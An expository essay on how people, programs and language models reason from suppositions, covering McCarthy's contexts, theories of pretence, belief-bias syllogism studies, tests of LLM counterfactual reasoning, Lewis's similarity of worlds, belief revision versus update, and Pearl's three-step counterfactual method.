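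What connects contexts are "lifting" formulas, which state how truths in one relate to truths in another. Call the actual context *a* and the imagined one *c*. The match owner might write:

1. ist(*a*, "I did not strike the match")
2. ist(*a*, "the match is dry")
3. ist(*c*, "I struck the match")
4. If ist(*a*, "the match is dry"), then ist(*c*, "the match is dry").
5. ist(*c*, "dry matches light on striking")

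From line 2 and the lifting formula in line 4, she gets ist(*c*, "the match is dry"). She can then enter *c*, which means writing the statements that hold there without the "ist" around them. Inside *c* she has "I struck the match", "the match is dry" and "dry matches light on striking", and she infers "it lit" by ordinary inference. When she leaves *c*, she has to put the "ist" back, which gives her ist(*c*, "it lit"). This does not contradict ist(*a*, "it did not light"). *A Uniform Quantificational Logic for Algebraic Notions of Context*, a later formal treatment, has explicit rules for entering and leaving contexts, and loosely compares them to the rule of modal logic that lets one put "necessarily" in front of anything one has proved.

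Contexts can do more than labels because the crossing rules are sentences in the agent's own language. The owner can replace line 4 with a general rule, such as "everything true of the weather in *a* is also true in *c*". She can also reason about the rule and give it exceptions. De Kleer's record-keeper cannot express any of this because it treats each statement as an unanalysed symbol. A context also remains available after she leaves it, so she can return to *c* the next day and ask whether the match would have set off the smoke alarm.

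McCarthy's aims went well beyond counterfactuals. He wanted to take a theory written for a narrow setting, with its time, place and vocabulary left unstated, and use it in a wider one. As a result, the formalism places few limits on what a context contains. The owner could set up a context in which she struck the match and it turned into a frog, and ist(*c*, "it is a frog") would be correct. To conclude what would have happened if she had struck the match, she also needs a reason to think that her lifting formulas brought in the right facts.

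### How people might do it

In *Pretense and Representation* (1987), the psychologist Alan Leslie argued that children who play pretend face the same problem. A two-year-old sees her mother hold a banana to her ear and talk into it. If the child stored "this is a telephone", she would damage what she knows about bananas and telephones while she is still learning about both. Leslie proposed that she copies the ordinary representation and "decouples" the copy from its normal connection to the world, rather like putting a sentence in quotation marks. The copy can then be false without misleading her.

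The child can still reason with the copy. In a game Leslie played with two-year-olds, each child pretended to fill two cups with juice. The experimenter then turned one upside down, shook it, and put it back. When asked for the empty cup, the children pointed to that one, although both had been empty throughout. They used their everyday knowledge that upturned cups spill to work out what had happened to the imaginary juice.

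In *Consider the Source*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000) treat pretence as one case of a much wider problem, which is that some information is useful within certain limits and dangerous outside them. For example, !Kung hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with a poison from the larvae of one local beetle. A hunter needs to know whether the larvae are toxic all year, how long the poison lasts on an arrow, and whether it works on lions as well as gazelles. Because people build inferences on other inferences, using one piece of information outside its limits can lead to many wrong conclusions.

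Cosmides and Tooby's solution is a "scope syntax", a system of tags and operators that mark where, when, for whom or according to whom a piece of information holds. "In autumn", "at Nyae Nyae", "Clifford claims that" and "suppose that" are all operators. Each one binds the statements under it, which can combine with one another but cannot be used elsewhere in the mind without their tag. Information with no tag may combine with anything, and Cosmides and Tooby call it "architecturally true". They think this untagged form is the oldest arrangement and still the default, since an animal that never stores anything it takes to be false has no use for a tag meaning "true".

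For example, a professor in her office supposes that her students believe she is not there. At the level of that supposition, she infers that they will not bother her, so she closes the door and turns off the light. "I am in my office" and "I am not in my office" are both active in her mind, but she does not derive a contradiction, because the rules of inference apply only within a level. But Cosmides and Tooby also hold that unmarked beliefs can usually enter the levels below. Something must therefore keep out "I am in my office" in particular, just as Thomason's copying rules keep out "I did not strike the match".

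In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich added a separate store for imagined worlds, the Possible World Box, to the usual picture of a mind with beliefs and desires. It holds a description of how things would be given some premise that the person may neither believe nor want to be true. When a child pretends that her pencil is a burning match, the premise goes into the box along with much of what she believes. A mechanism called the UpDater, which also revises ordinary beliefs when new information comes in, removes from the box whatever conflicts with the premise. A "Script Elaborator" supplies details that can't be inferred, such as whether she blows the match out or lights a candle with it.

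In all three proposals, people reason about imagined worlds with the same mechanisms they use for the real one. Nichols and Stich, who are the most explicit about this, hold that the representations in the box are in the same "code" as beliefs, so the same inference mechanism can process both. Sharing a mechanism makes the theory simpler, and it explains how two-year-olds can follow what happens to the pretend juice without first learning separate rules for how pretend liquids behave.

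The two accounts differ more over what pretending requires. For Leslie, the decoupled copy is part of a larger representation of someone pretending that a banana is a telephone. A child who pretends therefore already uses a concept of pretending, the same one she uses to understand her mother's pretending. Nichols and Stich reply that she only needs to put the premise in the right box. She can pretend without thinking about pretending, although she may need the concept to understand someone else's pretending.

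A mind could keep its suppositions apart from its beliefs with tags or with a separate store. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Nichols and Stich use "box" to mean a role that a representation plays, and a tag that changed what a representation could do would give it such a role. But the two accounts suggest different errors. If untagged information counts as true, a supposition that loses its tag becomes a belief. We should then expect some suppositions to leak into belief, and experimenters have looked for this.

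Their accounts of action conflict more clearly. According to Nichols and Stich, the contents of the Possible World Box never drive behaviour on their own. The child blows on her pencil because she has a real desire to behave roughly as she would if it were a burning match, and real beliefs about how people put out matches. Since she still believes that it is a pencil, she does not drop it when the pretend flame reaches her fingers. In Cosmides and Tooby's account, tagged information instead guides behaviour directly while the tag stays on, which they call acting "as if". Their examples include avoiding a shadow as if a leopard were hiding in it. Pretence and deception are the limiting cases, in which the agent knows that the information is false. Someone who avoids the shadow thinks a leopard may really be there, and an ordinary belief about that risk would explain her behaviour, so the example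 does not decide between the accounts. When the agent knows that the information is false, Nichols and Stich's account has the advantage of explaining why people who pretend stop short of doing anything that would make sense only if the pretence were true.

### What may leave the imagined world

Supposing something normally produces a conditional. In Thomason's system, the match owner concludes "if I had struck it, it would have lit". In de Kleer's, she gets "it lit" with a label that ties it to S, and in McCarthy's, she gets a statement about what holds in the context *c*. To conclude from the conditional that the match lit, she would also have to believe that she struck it.

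She may also keep anything she worked out without using the supposition. While imagining the strike, she might add up the matches in two other boxes and get 38. In a subproof, she would have to discard the sum and redo it outside. With de Kleer's labels, she can see that the sum doesn't depend on any assumption about the match, so she can believe it.

Sometimes the supposition leads to a contradiction. An agent that had an open mind about the supposition can then reject it. The benefit is less obvious for an agent that rejected it from the start. For example, a teacher might prove to her class that there is no largest prime number. She supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds one, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. She already knew that the supposition would lead to a contradiction, but her students learn that there could not be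 a largest prime, not just that there isn't one. Thomason's system builds this in by counting a statement as impossible if its negation would hold on the supposition that the statement is true.

If a supposition clearly could have been true, a contradiction probably means that the agent copied in a belief it should have left out. The match owner, for example, should not conclude from a contradiction that nobody could have struck the match. Engineers use the same reasoning to find faults. De Kleer describes LOCAL, a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits, which assumes that each component works as designed and predicts what a technician should measure. The technician knows that the circuit is broken, so the circuit LOCAL describes does not exist. When a prediction conflicts with a measurement, the program looks up which components the prediction relied on, and the fault must be among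 them.

An agent can also take a plan out of an imagined world. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a hunter looking at a monkey in a tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along a branch into the next tree, and if he comes along the branch, it will escape down the trunk. He supposes that the branch is not there, though he can see that it is. In that world he climbs the trunk and catches the monkey. So he breaks the branch first, which makes his supposition true, and then climbs. His steps follow the order of his suppositions. The match owner cannot make it true that she struck the match yesterday, because she cannot change what she did, but she can use what she supposed to decide what to do with the next match.

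An agent may also believe a conclusion it drew from a supposition if evidence shows that the supposition is true. In Cosmides and Tooby's example, Othello supposes that his wife Desdemona was unfaithful with Cassio and infers that Cassio, whom he thought his friend, has betrayed him. If he learns that the supposition is true, he may believe the conclusion as well. This rule can still lead to false beliefs when the evidence is poor. In the play, Othello takes a stolen handkerchief as proof, and once he has accepted the supposition, he is entitled to everything he inferred from it. His mistake is about the handkerchief, and no barrier between supposition and belief would have prevented it. It would have been leakage if he had come to believe in Cassio's betrayal merely because he had imagined it for a long time.

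## How well do people and language models keep the two apart?

Leakage can go in either direction. Someone asked to suppose that all cats bark may still insist that a cat called Rex miaows, or she may afterwards be a little less sure that real cats miaow. Psychologists have looked for both errors in people. More recently, computer scientists have looked for the first in language models, which store many facts as they are trained to predict text.

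### Logic against belief

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Someone who accepts the premises for the sake of argument should judge only whether the conclusion follows. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested how well people can do this. Twenty-four students read short passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs, each containing two premises. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed.

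The premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. A valid argument can only reach a false conclusion from a false premise, so a student who thinks that all cigarettes are addictive has to suppose something she would otherwise reject. The same premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everybody knows this is true.

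Evans and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64 students and then with 32. These are the percentages who said that the conclusion followed:

| Conclusion | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, and is believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Follows, but is unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Does not follow, but is believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Does not follow, and is unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

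When a conclusion followed from the premises but was hard to believe, between 38 and 54 per cent of the students rejected it. In the second experiment, 16 students saw only the premises and did about the same, so the passages did not cause the errors. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the information given. They were still right only 43 per cent of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97 per cent when the two agreed.

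Students also accepted many believable conclusions that did not follow, but this is weaker evidence of leakage. Nothing in the premises about cigarettes contradicts the claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Someone who is asked what the world would be like if the premises were true could reasonably keep believing that claim, just as the match owner keeps her belief about the oxygen in the room. Accepting it was a mistake here only because students were asked what the premises alone imply. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that students may feel entitled to rely on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out a conclusion.

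In the second experiment, 48 of the students explained their answers aloud. Of the 29 who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected it, only 1 mentioned both, and 14 brought in irrelevant information. It looks as though many of those who rejected the conclusion never reasoned from the supposition, though they may have reached their answers first and made up the explanations afterwards. Students who rejected such conclusions were not simply worse reasoners. In the third experiment, each student got two problems of this type, and 9 of the 16 who accepted the first conclusion accepted the second, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

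The effect has held up well. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used a six-syllogism test and found that 99 per cent of answers were correct when belief and logic agreed, and 55 per cent when they conflicted. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, participants got 70 per cent right when the syllogisms described an ordinary garden and 63 per cent when they described an unbelievable "genetic garden".

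The explanation has changed. In the experiment with 64 students, the students accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones by 49 percentage points when the conclusions were unbelievable, but by only 20 points when they were believable. Psychologists took this to mean that people reason better when they dislike a conclusion, perhaps because they check it more carefully. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 people had rated how sure they were that each syllogism was valid or invalid. It used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from their readiness to say "yes". People scored 0.62 at telling valid from invalid when conclusions were believable and 0.67 when they were unbelievable, and the data favoured practically no difference by about seven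 to one.

If that is right, belief mostly affects how willing people are to endorse a conclusion and has little effect on their ability to work out what follows from the premises. This is only an average, though, and Trippas and colleagues also found signs that beliefs affect the reasoning of more and less able reasoners differently.

### Cats that bark

Children have more trouble with such premises, but a game can help. Dias and Harris, in *Realidade X Fantasia*, gave children in Oxford eight problems that contradicted what they knew. One was "All cats bark. Rex is a cat. Does Rex bark?" The right answer to half of the problems was "no", as in "All milk is black. Jane is drinking milk. Is she drinking something white?" The experimenter also asked what noise cats make and what colour milk is, to check that the children knew the facts.

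In an earlier study, Dias and Harris had found that five- and six-year-olds did much better when the experimenter acted out the premises with toys, for instance by making toy cats bark. The toys might just have helped the children remember the premises, so in a new experiment with 20 children, the experimenter sometimes removed the toys before asking the question. The children got about 3.8 out of 4 problems right either way. In another experiment, 20 children heard about a planet inside a wooden box, where everything was different. Ten of them could see the toys through a peephole and averaged 3.9 out of 4. The other ten only heard the experimenter describe what she saw and averaged 3.55, which was not significantly worse.

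The last experiment used no toys. The experimenter told half of the 32 four-year-olds and half of the 32 six-year-olds to pretend that she came from another planet, where she had seen that all cats bark, and she spoke as if telling a story. She read the problems to the other children in an ordinary voice. At both ages, the children who heard about the planet gave more correct answers.

She had asked the children in the second group to pretend as well, telling them before she began that the stories would sound funny but that they should pretend everything in them was true. This evidently helped less than placing the barking cats on another planet. If people use some kind of mark to keep suppositions apart, children may find "on that planet" easier to keep in mind than "let's pretend". Children seem to need this help until they are about nine, and by ten they can usually reason from such premises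 without it.

Foss suggests in *When do children start to use syllogistic reasoning?* that a child who hears that all cows quack may just imagine quacking cows and say "yes" when asked whether Susie the cow quacks. She would get the right answer without drawing an inference. The black milk example does not rule this out, since a child who pictures black milk will also say that it isn't white. Foss therefore proposed testing four- and five-year-olds on problems such as "All pigs fly. Percy flies. Is Percy a pig?" Percy might be a bird, so "yes" does not follow. If make-believe led children to say "yes" here more often, it would be helping them stay with the imagined scene rather than reason about it. They would still have managed to keep their beliefs about real animals out of the scene.

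### When imagining something makes it seem true

The best-known evidence that imagining events can also affect beliefs about what really happened comes from memory research. In *Imagination Inflation* (1996), Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked adults how confident they were that various events had happened to them in childhood. Later they had the participants imagine some of those events and rate their confidence again. Imagining an event made people more confident that it had happened.

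Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued in 2001 that this was a statistical artefact, because people who give an event a very low rating the first time tend to give it a higher one the second time, whatever they do in between. Garry and colleagues replied that the artefact should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

Stories can have a similar effect. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the world, some of them wrong, and then gave them a general knowledge test. Readers picked up both right and wrong answers from the stories, and often thought they had known them before reading the stories. One would expect this if they remembered the information but forgot that it came from a story.

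Neither experiment quite tests an agent that knows its supposition is false. Few people can be certain that a minor event never happened to them when they were five, and a reader who meets a wrong fact in a story may not know it is wrong. The match owner has just seen that her match is unused, so she is much better protected against coming to believe that it lit.

### Language models and false premises

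*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* extended the research on syllogisms to language models. It tested the hypothesis that models, like people, tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable and invalid when it is not, and found that they do.

A syllogism supplies all its premises, but most counterfactual questions also require knowledge that the question leaves out. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

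In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt contained an instruction to assume that one thing causes another, followed by a question about whether something causes something else. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| The premise | Example | Correct in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| repeats stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
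| adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |
| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | high, and almost 100% for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted the models' stored knowledge, they did no better than chance. Neither asking GPT-4o to reason step by step nor using GPT-5's built-in reasoning solved the problem. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores show how models performed in 2025.

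Yamin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. After 160 worked examples, GPT-4o got about 90 per cent right when the premise added something new, but it improved only slightly when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. It also got better at ignoring irrelevant premises, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, got worse.

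To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. The networks learned to combine two stored facts into a third that they had never seen. Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned them on three kinds of counterfactual question in equal numbers, which correspond to these:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak in Paris?
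- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The networks soon learned the shortcut of repeating the last thing the premise mentioned. This gives "Italy" for the second question, which is right, but "Canada" for the third, which is wrong. They never became good at questions like the third, although one in three of their training examples was of that kind. Fine-tuning had taught them to use the premise but not to tell when it mattered. Networks fine-tuned to write out the steps between two ordinary facts did so perfectly, so further training does not in itself damage what a network has stored.

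The small networks used a premise they should have ignored, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 often ignored a premise they should have used. Yamin and colleagues suspect that companies train their commercial models to stick to the facts, which would make the models less likely to accept a false premise. They did not test this explanation on the commercial models.

The small networks did much better when their original training included counterfactual questions, with accuracy approaching 100 per cent even on the kind of question that was hardest for them. They learned even faster when a special symbol marked each counterfactual question, which suggests that marking suppositions helps networks as well as people. Yamin and colleagues add that such training can harm a model's performance on ordinary facts, but they give no figures.

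None of these tests shows whether a language model comes to treat a supposition as a fact. Imagining a childhood event can affect a person's memory, but a premise in a prompt does not change what the model has stored, so it cannot affect a separate conversation. The error could still occur later in the same conversation, if the model kept answering as though Paris were in Italy after the user had dropped the supposition. Testing for this would require asking an ordinary question about Paris after the counterfactual one.

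### What a wrong answer can mean

A model that is told to suppose Paris is in Italy, and says the Eiffel Tower would stand in France, may have let a stored fact override the premise. But it may also have accepted the premise and kept a different fact from the one the question's author intended. The tower is in Paris and in France, and if Paris were in Italy, those facts could not both be true. The expected answer, Italy, keeps the tower in Paris. A model that kept it in France instead would get the question wrong without any leakage. A model could also accept the premise, keep the intended fact, and fail to combine the two.

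The question about the cacti is even less clear. A model might agree that rain makes deserts expand and still answer "no" because cacti rot in wet soil. Follow-up questions would help separate these errors. If the model answers that Paris is in France in the imagined case, it has not accepted the premise. If it answers that Paris is in Italy but the tower is in Lyon, it has made an unusual choice about which real-world facts to keep.

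Another way to separate them is to build a task in which some of the errors cannot occur. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on number problems. Suppose every *y* in one problem is twice *x* plus a random amount that varies from pair to pair, and one pair is *x* = 3 and *y* = 7. The network has to predict what *y* would have been for that pair if *x* had been 5. It must work out the doubling from the other pairs, infer that the random amount was 1, keep that amount, and calculate 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. These are the steps of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for causal counterfactuals.

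All four types of network that Miller and colleagues compared could do this. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, was the most accurate when given enough pairs. It relied on attention, which lets it look back at earlier items and copy from them. Without attention, more pairs did not help, and the error stayed about as large as if the network had always guessed the average. Networks with more layers did better, as did those trained on more varied problems.

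In another task, the networks received data on how populations of predators and prey had changed over time, and had to predict how both would have changed from a different starting point. They could do this too, although here the transformer had the largest average error of the four, by a margin too small to mean much.

These networks can infer what would have happened, but their task doesn't involve the other two difficulties. Each problem supplies its own numbers, so they have no stored belief that *x* was 3, and their training always rewards them for keeping the random amount the same. Miller and colleagues' results therefore don't conflict with the poor scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5, because a system may be able to calculate the consequences of a supposition and still fail when the supposition contradicts something it has stored, or when it has to choose for itself what to keep the same.

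An agent can also be wrong about itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven language models make simple predictions, such as whether a house with a given number of rooms and floor area would sell for more than $1.5 million. They then asked each model to change the description so that its own prediction would be the opposite. To check the answer, they showed the changed description to the same model in a new conversation. They had also collected the model's predictions for every possible description (about 1,600 for houses), so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

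The models easily proposed changes that worked, because the changes were very large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But in 46 per cent of the cases where it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed. Such a large change gives little information about where its prediction would have switched.

When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for the smallest change that would work, most of the changes they proposed were too small to work. On a task about people's incomes, the share that worked fell from an average of 97 per cent to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest change more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

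Mayne and colleagues could rule out some explanations. At least one model, o3, could tell which change was smallest, since it always picked the nearest of four descriptions in a separate test. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures either. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of its failed changes failed under every wording.

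A more likely explanation is that the models did not predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote before answering. None of the samples considered what the model itself would say about the changed house. The model wrote as if some other system were making the predictions. Instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent, and those predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards models for knowledge about the outside world, but never for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

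## Which of its beliefs may the agent carry into the imagined world?

The match owner has to keep her belief that the match was dry and drop her belief that it did not light. Most people make this choice without noticing. A program would need a rule for it, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several since Goodman raised the problem in 1947.

### Goodman's problem

Goodman treated a counterfactual as an argument with some of its premises left out. On his account, the match would have lit if "it lit" follows from "I struck it", a law of nature, and some true statements about the circumstances. Suppose the law is that every dry match lights when someone strikes it in air. The owner knows that the match was dry, that there was air in the room, and that the match did not light. She can now argue in two ways:

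- I struck it, it was dry, and there was air. So it lit.
- I struck it, there was air, and it did not light. So it was not dry.

The second argument uses the same law. If every dry match lights when struck in air, then a match that is struck in air and doesn't light cannot be dry. In each argument, every premise except the supposition is true, and the premises are consistent with one another. She therefore has no logical reason to prefer "it would have lit" to "it would not have been dry".

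Goodman's diagnosis, as Chateaubriand (2011) sets it out, is that "It did not light" is compatible with the supposition but would not have stayed true if the supposition had been true. Goodman therefore allowed only premises that are "cotenable" with the supposition. A statement is cotenable with a supposition if it is not the case that the statement would have been false had the supposition been true. The owner may use "it was dry", for example, only if it is not the case that the match would not have been dry if she had struck it. But she was trying to rule out that counterfactual in the first place, and to do so she needs to know which statements are cotenable, so the definition is circular, as Chateaubriand notes.

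### The most similar worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis take the worlds where the supposition is true and let the agent keep whatever holds in those most like the actual world, instead of listing the permitted premises. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) counts "If A were the case, C would be the case" as non-vacuously true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. This condition doesn't assume that there is a closest world. There might be no closest world where a match is longer than it actually is, because for every world where it is slightly longer there is another where the difference is half as big.

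Lewis's condition does not specify what makes one world more similar to ours than another, and the everyday notion of similarity gives wrong answers. The philosopher Kit Fine objected with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". The sentence may well be true, but the condition seems to make it false, because a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails looks far more like ours than one where a nuclear war destroys civilisation.

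Lewis replied that the similarity behind counterfactuals need not match people's quick judgments of how similar two worlds are. He assumed a world with deterministic laws where Nixon never presses the button and the launch system works faultlessly, and compared four other worlds with it. A "miracle" in the table is an event that breaks the laws of the original world but not those of the world where it happens, since a law has no exceptions in its own world.

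| World | What happens in it | Why the first world must count as closer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The past is the same until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button and war follows. | |
| 2 | No law is broken, so the past differs from the original all the way back. | A long stretch of exactly matching history is worth a small miracle. |
| 3 | Nixon presses the button, but a second small miracle stops the signal. His fingerprint and a tape of the click remain. | A future that matches only roughly is not worth even a small miracle. |
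| 4 | Nixon presses the button, and a vast miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, down to the light leaving the window. | Even an exactly matching future is not worth a big miracle. |

From these comparisons Lewis derived a ranking:

1. It matters most to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly should be as large as possible.
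3. Third, even small and simple violations of law are worth avoiding.
4. Rough similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing, even where people care a great deal about those facts.

Under this ranking, the owner may keep her belief that the match was dry but not her belief that it did not light. The match was dry before the moment she imagines striking it, so a world where it was damp would exactly match less of actual history. Its failure to light came after that moment. Preserving that failure in a world with a dry match would require a second small miracle, and would gain only a future roughly like the actual one.

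But she can't carry over all her beliefs about the past. Lewis points out that if a match lay a foot from the striking surface until the moment of the strike, it would have to cross that foot instantly. The closest worlds therefore begin to differ from ours slightly before the strike, so that her hand has time to move.

Lewis also considered stipulating that the past stays the same until shortly before the supposed event. He thought this rule worked for ordinary cases, but it doesn't cover "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about any particular time. The rule would also make time travel and other exceptions impossible by definition, whereas he wanted the difference between past and future to follow from the ranking.

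Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases it does not follow. The difficulty comes from processes that almost never run backwards, such as burning. Suppose a match burned and its owner asks what would have happened if nobody had struck it. Take the room a few minutes later, move some molecules of smoke very slightly, and use the laws to work out what must have come before. Traced backwards, the smoke will almost certainly not gather into a match head, because that requires every molecule to be in exactly the right place. The result is a bizarre history in which nobody struck the match, followed by exactly the future that occurred. This world needs only one small miracle, like Lewis's first, but it matches the actual future instead of the actual past. An agent that only has to reason about matches could still fall back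 on the stipulation.

Others doubt that similarity between worlds can settle which beliefs carry over. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) collects several of their criticisms. Michael Morreau objects that nobody has any idea how to combine similarities in different respects into one overall ranking. Alan Hájek argues that even if the worlds where a dropped plate falls are the most similar to ours, the plate has some tiny chance of not falling, so it is not true that it would fall. Similarity also varies with what the speaker has in mind. In an example from W. V. Quine, a speaker who holds the weapons of the 1950s fixed may say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, while one who holds fixed the weapons Caesar knew may say he would have used catapults.

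Corrêa and de Oliveira propose measuring similarity instead. They represent each state of the world as a string of zeros and ones, and judge its closeness by the length of the shortest program that would produce the string. But when the event is local, they leave out distant stars and even the other side of the city. Somebody therefore has to decide which facts matter before using the measure, and that decision was a large part of the original problem.

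Lewis said that we should use what we know about counterfactuals to find the right similarity relation, not the other way round. The resulting ranking of worlds can still help an agent that learns it from familiar cases and applies it to new ones. It can't help the codebreaker as it stands, because she would need to rank impossible worlds.

### Revising a belief and updating for a change

A similar problem arises when new information contradicts what a database already holds. *Logics for belief base updating* reports that in the 1980s Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions that every reasonable revision of beliefs should satisfy. The basic idea, as Delgrande and Schaub informally describe it in *A Consistency-Based Approach for Belief Change*, is that the agent starts with the new sentence and adds back as many of its old beliefs as it consistently can.

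The agent can often do this in more than one way. If the match owner starts with "I struck the match" and the law about dry matches, she can add back "it was dry" or "it did not light", but not both. One answer is to rank beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the agent would be to give them up, and keep the more entrenched ones.

This gives the wrong result for the match. The owner can see that the match head is unburnt, but she only assumes that the match is dry, because it has been in a kitchen drawer. "It did not light" is therefore the more entrenched belief, so she keeps it and concludes that the match must have been damp. That would be sensible if she had just learned, perhaps from a video, that she had struck the match after all, but it doesn't answer the question of what would have happened if she had struck it.

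Which beliefs the agent keeps can also depend on how it stores them. In their lecture slides on belief revision, Nebel, Wölfl and Hué compare an agent that holds two separate beliefs, *a* and *b*, with one that holds the single belief "*a* and *b*". Suppose *a* is "the match did not light", *b* is "the match was dry", and each agent has to accept that the match lit. The first agent can drop *a* and keep *b*. The second loses *b* as well if it can only keep or drop whole sentences. An approach based only on what the beliefs mean treats the two agents alike.

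Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguished two reasons an agent might have to accept a new sentence. Sombé (1994), in *A glance at revision and updating in knowledge bases*, summarises them as a change of belief about an unchanged world and a change in the world itself. The first requires revision, and the second requires what Katsuno and Mendelzon call an update.

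The usual illustration is a room that contains a book and a magazine. An agent outside knows that exactly one of them is on the floor, but not which. If somebody tells the agent that the book is on the floor, it should conclude that the magazine isn't. If instead somebody sends in a robot to put the book on the floor, the agent shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

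Suppose the agent allows for two worlds, one with only the book on the floor and one with only the magazine there, and then learns that the book is on the floor. To revise its beliefs, it considers both worlds together and keeps the one where the new sentence is already true. To update them, it takes each world separately and changes it only as much as needed to make the sentence true. The first world stays as it was, and the second becomes a world with both objects on the floor. Imaging, a rule for changing probabilities, moves probability from world to world in much the same way.

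An update fits the match example better than a revision does, because the owner is asking what a strike would have done. But she still has to decide what counts as the smallest change to her world. In her actual world, the match is dry, unstruck and unlit. If she makes "I struck it" true and keeps the law, she can change either "unlit" to "lit" or "dry" to "damp". Each option changes one further fact, so counting the changes gives a tie.

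### Mechanisms and background conditions

Judea Pearl's causal models break this tie by giving laws a direction. A model consists of variables and equations, and each equation states how some variables determine another. For the match, one equation sets "lit" to true if "struck", "dry" and "air" are all true. No equation sets "dry" according to whether the match lit. When the owner supposes that she struck the match, she recalculates whatever depends on striking and leaves the rest unchanged. She therefore keeps the dryness and drops "it did not light". Goodman's second argument no longer works, because it needed to use the law in reverse, from effect to cause.

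A model with numbers shows the full method. Take the woman who missed her train and wonders what would have happened if she had left home ten minutes earlier. She got up at 7:30, left at 8:08, and the train went at 8:30. Suppose that three equations describe her morning:

- Departure = time of getting up + 38 minutes.
- Arrival = departure + 20 minutes + traffic delay.
- She catches the train if she arrives by 8:30.

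The traffic delay is a background condition, which means that the model does not explain it. On 60 per cent of mornings there is no delay, on 30 per cent it is 5 minutes, and on 10 per cent it is 15 minutes. She never found out how long it was that morning. Pearl's method has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** She uses what happened to learn about the background conditions. Without a delay she would have arrived at 8:28 and caught the train, so there must have been one. Of the 40 per cent of mornings with a delay, three quarters have the short one. She now gives the 5-minute delay a probability of 75 per cent and the 15-minute delay 25 per cent.
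2. **Action.** She deletes the equation for departure and sets departure to 7:58. Nothing else changes, so in the imagined world she still got up at 7:30.
3. **Prediction.** She runs the remaining equations. With the short delay she arrives at 8:23 and catches the train, and with the long one she arrives at 8:33 and misses it.

If she had left at 7:58, she would therefore have had a 75 per cent chance of catching the train. Skipping the first step and using the ordinary frequencies would have given her 90 per cent. That is the right forecast for someone planning to leave at 7:58 on an ordinary morning, but she knows that this morning was worse than usual.

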